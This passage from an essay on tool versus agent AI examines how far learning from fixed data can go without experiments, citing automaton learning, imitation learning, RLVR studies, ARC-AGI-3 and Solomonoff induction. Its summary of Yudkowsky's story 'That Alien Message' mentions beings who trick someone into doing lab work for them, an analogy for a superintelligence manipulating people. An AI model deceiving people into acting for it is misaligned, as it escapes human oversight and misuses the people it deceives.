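A learner that chooses its own data can need less computation as well as less data. The best-known case concerns the *finite automaton*, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string of symbols one by one, moves between states according to a table, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. *DFA learning*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a machine that accepts a string of a's and b's if the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. This machine needs four states to track the remainder.

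Suppose a learner wants to work out the table but can see only which strings the machine accepts and rejects. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) summarises her method for doing this, which uses two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner chooses a string and sees whether the machine accepts it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete table and is either told that it is right or given a string that the table classifies incorrectly.

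The learner tells states apart by adding the same ending to different strings. For example, the counting machine rejects both "b" and "bb". If the learner adds one more b to each, the machine rejects "bb" but accepts "bbb", so "b" and "bb" must have left it in different states. When the learner finds no more such differences, it proposes a table, and any counterexample leads it to a state it had missed.

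The number of tests stays manageable. *DFA learning* gives an upper limit of m²(1 + k) + m log n membership queries for a machine with m states and k symbols, where n is the length of the longest counterexample. For a machine with 100 states and two symbols, and counterexamples up to 1,000 symbols long, the limit is about 31,000 queries. By comparison, two symbols can form more than a million different strings of length 20.

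A learner that cannot choose its examples is in a much worse position. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant proved that a fast method of learning finite automata from given examples could break RSA, a widely used encryption system. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result holds even if the method predicts only slightly better than a coin toss.

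Kearns and Valiant's proof treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In a system like RSA, the encryption key is public, so the eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each one gives her an example of decryption. If she could learn the decryption rule from these examples, the system would be insecure. They show that finite automata can encode problems of this kind.

The eavesdropper's examples contain enough information to determine the rule, but nobody knows a fast way to find it. An oracle with unlimited computing power could learn the rule from those examples. No amount of computing power would help in the parasite example, because the records of X and Y could not show which caused the other. The proof assumes that the examples can come from any distribution, including very unhelpful ones, so it doesn't show that every collection of examples is this hard to learn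 from.

Angluin's method needs equivalence queries as well as membership queries, which test chosen strings. Angluin explains in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (1990) that membership queries alone can fail on a machine that works like a password. If the machine accepts only one string of 20 zeros and ones, the learner may have to try 1,048,575 strings to be sure which one. The narrow band of concentrations poses the same difficulty. She also proved that no fast method can identify every automaton exactly from equivalence queries alone.

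A scientist can't use an equivalence query to study nature, since nobody has the correct table. Angluin's 1988 paper suggests checking the proposed table against random examples instead. If the table were wrong in at least 1% of cases, the chance that 300 random examples would all agree with it would be less than 5%. A learner that uses this check combines chosen tests with passive data and ends up with a table that is probably nearly right.

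For somewhat more complicated machines, even free choice of tests does not help. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov considered combinations of automata, such as a device that accepts a string if at least one of several machines accepts it. Under standard assumptions about encryption, no fast method can learn to predict such a device, even if it can test any strings it chooses before making its prediction. The argument again rests on an eavesdropper, who cannot break some encryption systems even if she can have any coded messages she chooses decrypted before she receives the one she has to crack. An agent that can experiment would face the same barrier here as an oracle.

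### Measuring what an experiment would teach

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a general measure of an experiment's value in 1956. It starts from *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a scientist gives several explanations the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, her entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ runs over the explanations. Two equally likely explanations give 1 bit, and 1,024 equally likely ones give 10 bits. The expected information gain of an experiment e is her entropy now minus the average entropy she expects to have after seeing the result y:

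EIG(e) = H(now) − Σ P(y | e) H(after seeing y)

Here Σ adds up over the possible results, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

The enzyme (X) and the parasite's death (Y), for example, agree in 90% of the company's records. Suppose the chemists consider only two explanations, that X causes Y and that Y causes X, and think them equally likely. They then start with 1 bit of uncertainty.

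Another passive record would have an expected information gain of 0 bits, because each possible record is equally likely under both explanations.

If the chemists block the enzyme instead, the parasite dies with probability 0.9 if X causes Y and 0.5 if Y causes X, so they expect a death with probability 0.7. The two possible results would leave them here:

| Result of setting X to 1 | Chance of this result | Probability that X causes Y afterwards | Remaining entropy |
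|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite dies | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.940 bits |
| Parasite survives | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.650 bits |

The average remaining entropy is 0.7 × 0.940 + 0.3 × 0.650, or about 0.853 bits, so the experiment is expected to yield about 0.147 bits. Further trials yield less and less, because the chemists have only 1 bit to gain. Ten trials together yield about 0.76 bits.

The same measure explains why choosing helped so much with the cut-off and so little with the narrow band. Locating either one among 1,000 possible positions takes about 10 bits. For the cut-off, a test in the middle of the remaining range is equally likely to come out either way, so it yields a full bit, and ten tests are enough. If each test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it yields at most 0.53 bits, and the chemists need at least 19 tests on average. For the band, whichever concentration the chemists test first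 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it, so even the best first test yields only about 0.011 bits.

### Why an agent can always match a tool, in principle

Gwern's superset argument is that an agent can never do worse than a tool because it can always decline to act. The argument does not depend on these details. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) uses the same reasoning to show that active learning never requires more labels than passive learning, because an active learner can always ask for the labels of a random sample and run the best passive method on them.

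The statistician I. J. Good proved a related theorem about decisions in 1967. Suppose someone has to choose an action a, whose value U(a) depends on facts she is unsure of, and can first see a piece of evidence y for free. Then

max E[U(a)] ≤ E[max E[U(a) | y]]

where E means the average by her own probabilities and max means the value of the best action. The left side is what she expects if she chooses now. The right side is what she expects if she looks at y first and then chooses. Looking can't lower her expectation, because she could always ignore what she saw.

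Suppose the company must decide whether to develop a drug that blocks the enzyme. It will gain £10 million if X causes Y and lose £10 million if Y causes X. At even odds, the drug is worth nothing on average. If the chemists run one trial first, the company can go ahead only if the parasite dies, which would raise the probability that X causes Y to 0.64. It would then expect to gain about £2.9 million, and this happens 70% of the time, so the trial is worth £2 million.

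But if a failed drug would lose the company £30 million, the trial is worth nothing, although it still yields 0.147 bits of information. Even after a death, the company would expect to lose about £4.3 million by going ahead, so it would drop the drug whatever the trial showed. Good's theorem guarantees only that free information won't leave the company worse off, and premise 3 claims more than that. Gwern accepts that his own proof has the same gap, since a reader could grant it and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent.

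The theorem also covers only information that costs nothing and harms no one to obtain. If the trial worth £2 million cost £3 million to run, the company would do better without it. A doctor could use binary search to find the highest safe dose of a drug, but about half the doses she tried might harm a patient.

Another problem with the superset argument is that it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers get whatever system their training produces. Gwern notes that an agent needs enough data to learn when to hold back, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. He adds that agents are harder to build, can take much more computing power to train, and may need more data overall because some of it goes into training their extra flexibility. He still expects agents to outperform tools eventually, and thinks their lead will probably grow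 as datasets and computers get bigger and tasks get harder.

In the search for the cut-off, an agent that learns from rewards which concentration to test next would have to get through many searches before it settled on halving the range, and it might waste tests until then. An engineer can write the halving rule in a few lines. Binary search and Angluin's method are both fixed procedures that people worked out, and neither requires an agent trained by RL, so a scaffolded predictor can also use them to learn from less data. Good rules may be much harder to write for problems in which each action changes what the system faces next.

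The superset argument also applies only when the agent is compared with a system that has fewer options. A fixed-data predictor has fewer options, but it's less clear that an adviser does if its chemists will run any experiment it proposes. The adviser and chemists together can obtain the same results as the agent, though perhaps more slowly.

### Choosing an experiment and running it

Calculating that blocking the enzyme should yield 0.147 bits requires no experiment, only the probability of each explanation and the probability of each result if that explanation is true. These are predictions, so an oracle can make them. It could rank fifty experiments by how informative they would be without running any. Of Karnofsky's two lines of instructions, this ranking belongs to the one that tools and agents share, in which the system calculates the best action.

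For a simple search, an oracle could plan every test in advance. It could print a chart that starts with "test 0.5" and gives the next concentration for each result. A chart for ten tests would have 1,023 boxes, and a chemist could follow it without consulting the oracle again. For experiments with many possible results, the chart would quickly become too big to print. People would then have to enter each result and ask what to test next, so the oracle would be acting as an adviser.

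Working out the best experiment can be difficult, but it is just as difficult for agents. Dasgupta calls his general method for choosing queries "hopelessly intractable" and meant it only to prove what is possible. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) presents a method for noisy data that uses at most the optimal number of queries multiplied by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles that factor.

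The calculation also depends on the list including the right explanation. Suppose hidden acid both shuts down the enzyme and kills the parasites, but the chemists consider only "X causes Y" and "Y causes X". When they block the enzyme, half the parasites die, as "Y causes X" predicts. After enough trials, they will be almost certain of this wrong explanation. They could discover the mistake by killing parasites some other way and checking the enzyme, which would be shut down in half of them instead of the nine-tenths they expect. But the formula would now give that experiment a value close to zero, because it leaves out the possibility that both explanations are wrong. An agent that chose its experiments using the same formula and the same list of explanations would make the same mistake.

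Before the first trial, the best forecast an oracle with these two explanations can give is a 70% chance that the parasite will die. To improve on that forecast, the oracle needs someone or something to block the enzyme and report what happens.

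## What machine learning shows about fixed data and interaction

An oracle that leaves its experiments to people could still have another weakness if systems that never act learn less well. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Researchers have tested related claims by comparing systems trained on fixed records with systems that act and learn from the results.

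"Interaction" can mean several things. *Interaction in training* means that a system's actions affect what it learns from next. A chess program interacts in training if it plays games and its developers adjust it according to who won. *Interaction in use* means that a finished system can try something, see what happens and try again. A programming assistant does this when it runs code, reads the error message and corrects the code. Both can take place entirely inside a computer, whereas a *physical experiment* changes something in the outside world, such as a dish of parasites.

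A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a company could train a model without interaction, on old laboratory records, and then let it direct a laboratory robot. Premise 1 is mostly about physical experiments, but most of the evidence from machine learning comes from games, simulators and mathematics, where a computer can return the result of an action using very few resources.

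### Copying an expert

In *behaviour cloning*, developers record what an expert did in many situations and train a system on this fixed data to predict the expert's next action. The system never acts during training, and it only makes predictions until someone connects them to the controls.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how small errors can compound. Suppose a system learns to steer from recordings of a driver who never leaves the middle of the road, and it mispredicts the driver's steering once in 1,000 steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 steps. But one mistake may put the car on the verge, which the recordings do not cover. If the system then gets every later step wrong, the average rises to about 5 mistakes, or about 19 on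 a drive twice as long. In general, a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert met can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, adds interaction to training. The learner drives, and the expert says what he would have done in each situation the learner reached. The developers add these answers to the data, retrain the learner and repeat. If the expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T².

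"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. More recorded laps from a human player did not improve behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely included recovery from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the player trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed how to get free. The difference was much smaller for reading handwritten words letter by letter, where an earlier guess affects only a small part of the next input. DAgger read 85.5% of letters correctly, against 83.6% for ordinary supervised training.

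Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the penalty comes from how the learner is scored and how the errors are counted. They use the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. Developers train language models on the same loss. Foster and colleagues then treat each demonstration as a whole. Until it first departs from the expert, a learner meets only situations that the expert's own behaviour leads to, so the expert's records are enough to estimate how often it will ever depart. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that

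loss ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the highest total score a run can earn, N is the number of rules the learner chooses between, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidate rules, 10,000 demonstrations and δ at 5%, the learner loses at most about 0.85% of R, however many steps a run has. If the possible score grows with the length of the run, the loss grows in proportion to the length rather than its square. They also prove that no method, even one that lets the learner practise while the expert corrects it, can improve on this rate for every set of candidate rules.

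The guarantee assumes that one of the candidate rules matches the expert exactly and that the number of candidates does not grow with the length of the run. The kart experiment probably violated the first assumption, because its learner was a linear formula applied to an image of 25 by 19 pixels, which is unlikely to reproduce a human player. In Foster and colleagues' own tests, the learner had the same kind of neural network as the expert. Longer runs did not worsen its performance in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but they did when the task was to close brackets in the right order, because longer strings need a more complex rule.

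Compounding errors are therefore a weaker argument against passive training than they once seemed. If an oracle had learned to imitate good scientists, its errors would not necessarily compound over a long project.

Foster and colleagues also describe a case in which acting helps enormously. In a similar case, an apprentice watches a chemist and knows that she follows one of two protocols, which differ only in rare cases. Her protocol is recorded in a notebook in the next room, but she never opens it because she already knows which one it is. An apprentice who can only watch has to wait for a rare case to find out, whereas one who can go and read the notebook finds out at once. DAgger would not help here, because its learner practises the chemist's job and never looks for information. Foster and colleagues call their own version of the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that practising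 a task and exploring are different advantages.

### When early choices decide what the records contain

Exploring is most valuable when a learner must get several steps right before it sees anything useful. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) calculate how much data it takes to learn such tasks from passive records in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose a new drug takes ten steps to make, and at each step the chemists can add any of four reagents. One reagent keeps the batch usable, and the other three visibly spoil it. Only a batch that survives all ten steps yields a compound, which may or may not work.

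If the chemists choose reagents at random, about one batch in a million (4¹⁰) will survive to the end. Out of 10,000 random batches, about 2,500 survive the first step, 39 the fourth and two the sixth, and probably none survives the eighth. Someone who studies the records of these batches can work out roughly the first six reagents. The records contain no information about whether the final compound works, so better analysis would not reveal it.

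A chemist who learns as she goes can start each batch with the reagents that have already worked. She spoils at most three batches at each step, so she will finish the compound within 31 batches.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the number of runs a passive learner needs grows at least in proportion to

A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²

where A is the number of actions available, H is the number of steps, S is the number of situations the system can be in, and ε is how far below the best possible result the learner may fall. In the example, A is 4, H is 10 and S is 11 (ten stages and "spoiled"), which gives the factor of 4¹⁰. With only one step, passive and active learning are about equally efficient. Xiao and colleagues also show that it doesn't generally help to collect the records by following a recipe that is already good. Halving its remaining shortfall can still take an exponential number of runs.

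The difficulty depends on how the records were collected. If the chemists had stored half-finished batches from every stage, they could test each of the 40 combinations of stage and reagent directly. Xiao and colleagues note that the amount of data needed is then no longer exponential, even though the learner still makes no choices.

The theorem also assumes that whoever collects the records follows a rule fixed in advance and ignores the results of earlier runs. Scientists instead read about the reagents that worked and start from there, so an oracle trained on scientific papers benefits from other people's exploration. But the problem returns for steps that no paper covers. If chemists have published the first six steps, the remaining four allow 256 combinations, and an oracle may have no records of any of them. An oracle that advises the chemists could guide them to a finished compound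 in at most 13 more batches.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Proposing those batches is a skill, and a system might have to practise experimenting to acquire it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system can learn the skill from records alone and then use it on new problems.

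The main experiment by Lampinen and colleagues used small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and recorded what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best intervention. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the expert's actions, without letting it interact with the worlds during training.

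The training records also left out any case where D influenced E, even indirectly. The network then acted in worlds where D strongly influenced E. It ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value of E.

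In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment only on those five, including in combinations it had not seen in training.

The network did need to interact after training. It did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments or let it only watch the variables change by themselves. This fits the causal hierarchy theorem, since neither the training records nor passive observation could show which causes operated in a new world.

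Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained only to predict the next word. In a game described in text, one feature of an object (its colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the model could change features to find out which. It saw four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, then played a game in which the answer was the third. It succeeded only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The choice of examples also mattered. For each condition, they tried ten sets and kept the one that worked best on games involving the two familiar features.

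Explanations could even resolve an ambiguity in the data. In another task, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Networks that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape. A predictor that reads scientific papers gets explanations along with results, so it can learn more than it would from the measurements alone.

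These results count against the claim that a system must learn to experiment by experimenting. However, the worlds were tiny and had no feedback loops, and the network could choose from only a few experiments. The expert's strategy was also easy to copy, since it amounted to trying each variable in turn. The experiment also did not test whether a passive learner can invent a better way of experimenting than the one in its records. Lampinen and colleagues expect that systems with some active training will usually develop more robust strategies.

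### Learning from the results of play

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the best-known case of a system surpassing the experts whose records it learned from. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe its training in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games, and it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They then had the network play against versions of itself and strengthened the choices that led to wins. The resulting network beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

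Self-play also supplied better data for judging positions. A network trained to predict the winner from positions in the human games largely memorised those games. Its error was 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. A network trained on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, had an error of about 0.23 on both.

But the finished program still used what it had learned from people. It played better when the original network suggested moves for its search than when the self-play network did. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on a single best one.

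The following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) removed the human games in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and the rules. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. For comparison, they trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

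AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence for interaction in training, at least in Go, but much weaker evidence about physical experiments. The rules of Go settle the result of every possible game, so unlimited calculation from the rules could have revealed everything AlphaGo Zero learned. A computer can play millions of games because it can apply those rules exactly, but nobody has an equally exact program for what a new compound does to a parasite.

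### What reinforcement learning adds to language models

Language models are first trained to predict text that people have already written. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports how much one such model improved through reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful solutions more likely. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

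The model interacted with a checking program during training, but afterwards it could simply answer questions. It would then fit the definition of an oracle, which concerns what a system does, not how it learned. The improvement is therefore an argument against relying only on fixed data, but not against systems that only answer questions.

Researchers disagree about what the improvement consists of. RL may teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may make the model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. To tell these apart, they give a model many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

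pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems. After RL, it solves one of them 60% of the time and never solves the other:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After RL | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

RL has made this model far better on a single attempt and worse when it has 256.

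*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in real models. As reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) went on, the range of problems that a model could solve with many attempts often narrowed. The trained models' solutions were ones that the original models could already produce. The paper found little difference between the six RLVR methods it compared. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a reason to expect this: without an outside source of exploration, RLVR mostly changes how often a model produces solutions that it could already write.

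Others dispute that this is all RLVR does. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable. Overtraining on problems the model already solves could explain the overall decline. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the original model's on two benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that RL can take a model beyond its original abilities with a suitable curriculum.

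In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes inside a model as well as in its answers. With RL, the share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also trained simple classifiers to detect, from the model's internal activity, mistakes planted in its reasoning. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of training examined, which suggests that RL did not improve the model's internal representation of errors. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model already had the knowledge. That is plausible for most of the problems, but it does not explain the 2.4-point rise in the share solved within 256 attempts.

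Part of the disagreement comes from treating 256 failures as proof that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. If RL later raises that chance to 50%, one researcher could say that the model has a new ability, and another that it always had the ability but rarely used it. The published evidence is stronger for RL making models more reliable than for it giving them new abilities. That evidence also comes from training runs that are probably much smaller than those at the leading AI companies.

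Greater reliability can matter a lot for discovery when each attempt is slow to test. If a computer can check each answer, a scaffolded predictor with a 1% success rate can make 256 attempts and keep one that works. If each attempt requires a month in the laboratory, the same predictor will need an average of 100 experiments to succeed once, while a model with a 60% success rate will need fewer than two. But the mathematics results don't show that RL would improve the success rate this much if each training signal also took a month to obtain.

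A fixed-data predictor can also gain some of the benefits of interaction through *distillation*, in which developers train one model on another model's answers. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RLVR, could give a model new patterns of reasoning. DeepSeek reported that a smaller model trained on R1's written solutions solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained directly with RL. The distilled model had no RL training of its own, although it depended on R1 having had it.

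### Whether human data will run out

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argue that learning from human data has a limit. They say that AI systems have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve them in mathematics, programming and science. That data also lacks theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Silver and Sutton expect future systems to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam score.

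Silver and Sutton also argue that a system without contact with the world will become an "echo chamber" of what people already believe. A model trained to imitate human thought 300 years ago might have reasoned in terms of Newton's mechanics, and one trained a thousand years ago in terms of religion. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles. Silver and Sutton see a similar problem when people rate a system's proposals without trying them, since the system can't learn a strategy that is better than the raters realise.

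This comes close to stating premise 1. However, the essay supports it mainly with examples, and the most successful ones do not involve physical experiments. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs, started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning. As with Go, a computer could check every attempt exactly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience is slower. A new drug would still need real-world trials, and they suggest that such delays might limit how quickly AI can improve itself.

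Developers can also run out of human data without running out of fixed data. Once AlphaProof has written 100 million proofs, they can train a predictor on that fixed set. Collecting new data doesn't require an agent trained by rewards either, because the software around a scaffolded predictor can do it. Genewein and colleagues' point that systems may have to generate their own data therefore supports the need for experiments more than the need for agents that run them.

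### A test of exploration

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests how well AI systems learn through interaction. It puts them into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so they have to act to find out what their actions do and what the goal is. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all of the environments, while the best score by a leading AI model at the launch in March was 0.50%.

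Scores rose quickly after that. The foundation gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.16% in July. In September, it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Both came from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its chosen actions and manages the record of what has happened. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's context (the text available to it as it works). The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

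The higher score suggests that skill at exploring depends heavily on the software around a model as well as on the model itself. This is relevant to scaffolded predictors, whose engineers also rely on separate software to keep track of experiments. Experimenting in these environments is much easier than in a laboratory, though, because they respond immediately and failed attempts don't use up materials.

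ARC-AGI-3 measures how well finished systems explore and does not compare passive with active training. Companies train their leading models on large collections of text and then by reinforcement learning, so researchers can't tell from the scores how much each kind of training contributed. To find out, they would have to test two versions of one model in the same harness, one trained only on existing records and the other also trained on the results of its own actions.

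## How far a predictor can get on data that already exist

Suppose an oracle had read every measurement scientists have recorded but received no new ones. Some writers think a good enough reasoner could still work out much of what people want to know about nature. Others think it would soon have to wait for new results like everyone else. If the first group is right, premise 1 matters much less, because people have already run most of the experiments an oracle would need.

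### How much a better reasoner could infer

In *That Alien Message*, which is mostly a short story, Yudkowsky argues that a much better reasoner would need very little evidence. The people in the story are cleverer than we are, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The pattern stops after about a month and a half, by which time it has delivered 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. Scientists work out that the bits form a grid, and after some years two theories survive. Either the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a simple program that updates a grid of cells step by step. To avoid theories that only fit the data in hindsight, the scientists show bright students the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other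 224.

Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits the five-dimensional theory and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid forces a major revision of the physics, and by the fifth the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. That limit still leaves room for a lot of inference, since 33 bits are enough to pick out one person among eight billion.

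Most data fall far short of it, though. Yudkowsky also says that a reasoner can learn nothing from a bit about a quantity that the bit isn't correlated with. The drug company's records of the enzyme and the dead parasites are like this, since no number of them could show which caused the other.

In *could a superintelligence deduce*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal applied this kind of objection to the apple. The physicist points out that a video of two falling apples shows them moving down side by side, with no visible pull towards each other. Under Newton's theory they do attract each other, but if each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force is under three trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, apparently through a slip in dividing by the mass.)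 A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity does.

The video also fits simpler explanations. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything equally. To prefer Newton's explanation, the reasoner would have to suppose that an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies off screen. In the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure the attraction between two balls. titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and of some grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated. The software used neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so anyone who had deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong.

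Yudkowsky and titotal may disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, whereas titotal took him to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely. Suppose general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than some rival, and a reasoner halves its confidence in a theory for each extra bit. The rival then starts about 10³⁰ times more probable. If both theories predict the same three frames, seeing those frames doesn't change that ratio, so the reasoner could be considering the right theory and still have no reason to act on it.

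A small drift in the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight near the sun finally favoured general relativity. Astronomers needed telescopes and an eclipse to measure these, but they did not need to intervene in what they were observing. So titotal's examples support two different claims. Cavendish ran an experiment, while the astronomers made observations that a passive oracle could have read about with no disadvantage. titotal's conclusion that laws of physics require "the actual experiments" is too strong if it excludes the astronomers' kind of evidence.

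Even the clever people in Yudkowsky's story use experiments in the end. They persuade the aliens to give them Internet access and read the aliens' physics papers, which contain the results of experiments the people hadn't run themselves. They also trick somebody into doing laboratory work for them by mixing vials of something like protein.

### What Solomonoff's theorem guarantees

Yudkowsky measures reasoners against *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes it as combining Epicurus's rule of keeping every theory that fits the data with William of Ockham's preference for simple theories.

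The method treats every possible computer program as a theory of where the data came from. If the shortest program for a theory is K bits long, the theory starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. A 10-bit theory starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit theory. The method drops theories or lowers their weight when they make bad predictions, and it predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of the remaining theories according to their weights.

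A simplified version shows why this works so well. Suppose the data are a string of zeros and ones produced by a program without any randomness, and the predictor always predicts the symbol favoured by theories with more than half of the remaining weight. Each time it is wrong, it discards those theories, so at most 2⁻ᵐ of the weight is left after m mistakes. The true theory is never wrong, so its weight of 2⁻ᴷ always remains, which means m cannot be larger than K. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor will make at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the string goes on forever.

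Solomonoff's theorem extends this to worlds with randomness. Let q be the probability that the method gives to a 1 as the next symbol, and p the probability that someone who knew the true law would give it. Then, adding over every prediction the method ever makes,

Σ E[(q − p)²] ≤ K ln 2

where E means the average over the ways the random data might turn out. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. If K is 1,000, the total can't exceed about 693. The method can therefore miss the right probability by 0.1 or more about 69,000 times at most on average. With one symbol per second, as in Yudkowsky's story, that many symbols would arrive in 19 hours.

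No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because it involves infinitely many programs. The bound also gets worse as the world gets more complicated. For a law that takes a million bits to write down, the same calculation gives about two years' worth of seconds instead of 19 hours' worth.

For oracles, a more serious limit is that the theorem covers only the sequence the predictor sees. Suppose a hospital gives a drug only to patients with high blood pressure. Solomonoff's method would learn to predict the hospital's next file almost as well as anyone could. It might still be badly wrong about what the drug does to patients with normal blood pressure. This would not break the bound, because no file describes such a patient taking it.

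The same gap appears in theories about agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's approach to choose actions that earn reward. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the way it actually behaves, but if its starting beliefs are stubborn enough, it may never explore. For example, it could play one mediocre slot machine forever, as long as that machine pays something on average. It would become excellent at forecasting that machine's payouts but never find out that the next machine paid ten times as much.

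*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes an outsider who watches an agent and treats its whole history of actions and results as one long sequence. Solomonoff-style bounds apply to the outsider's predictions, but only while the agent keeps behaving in the same way. The paper also considers a learner with a mentor. If the learner's predictions become accurate for both its own behaviour and the mentor's, it will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor.

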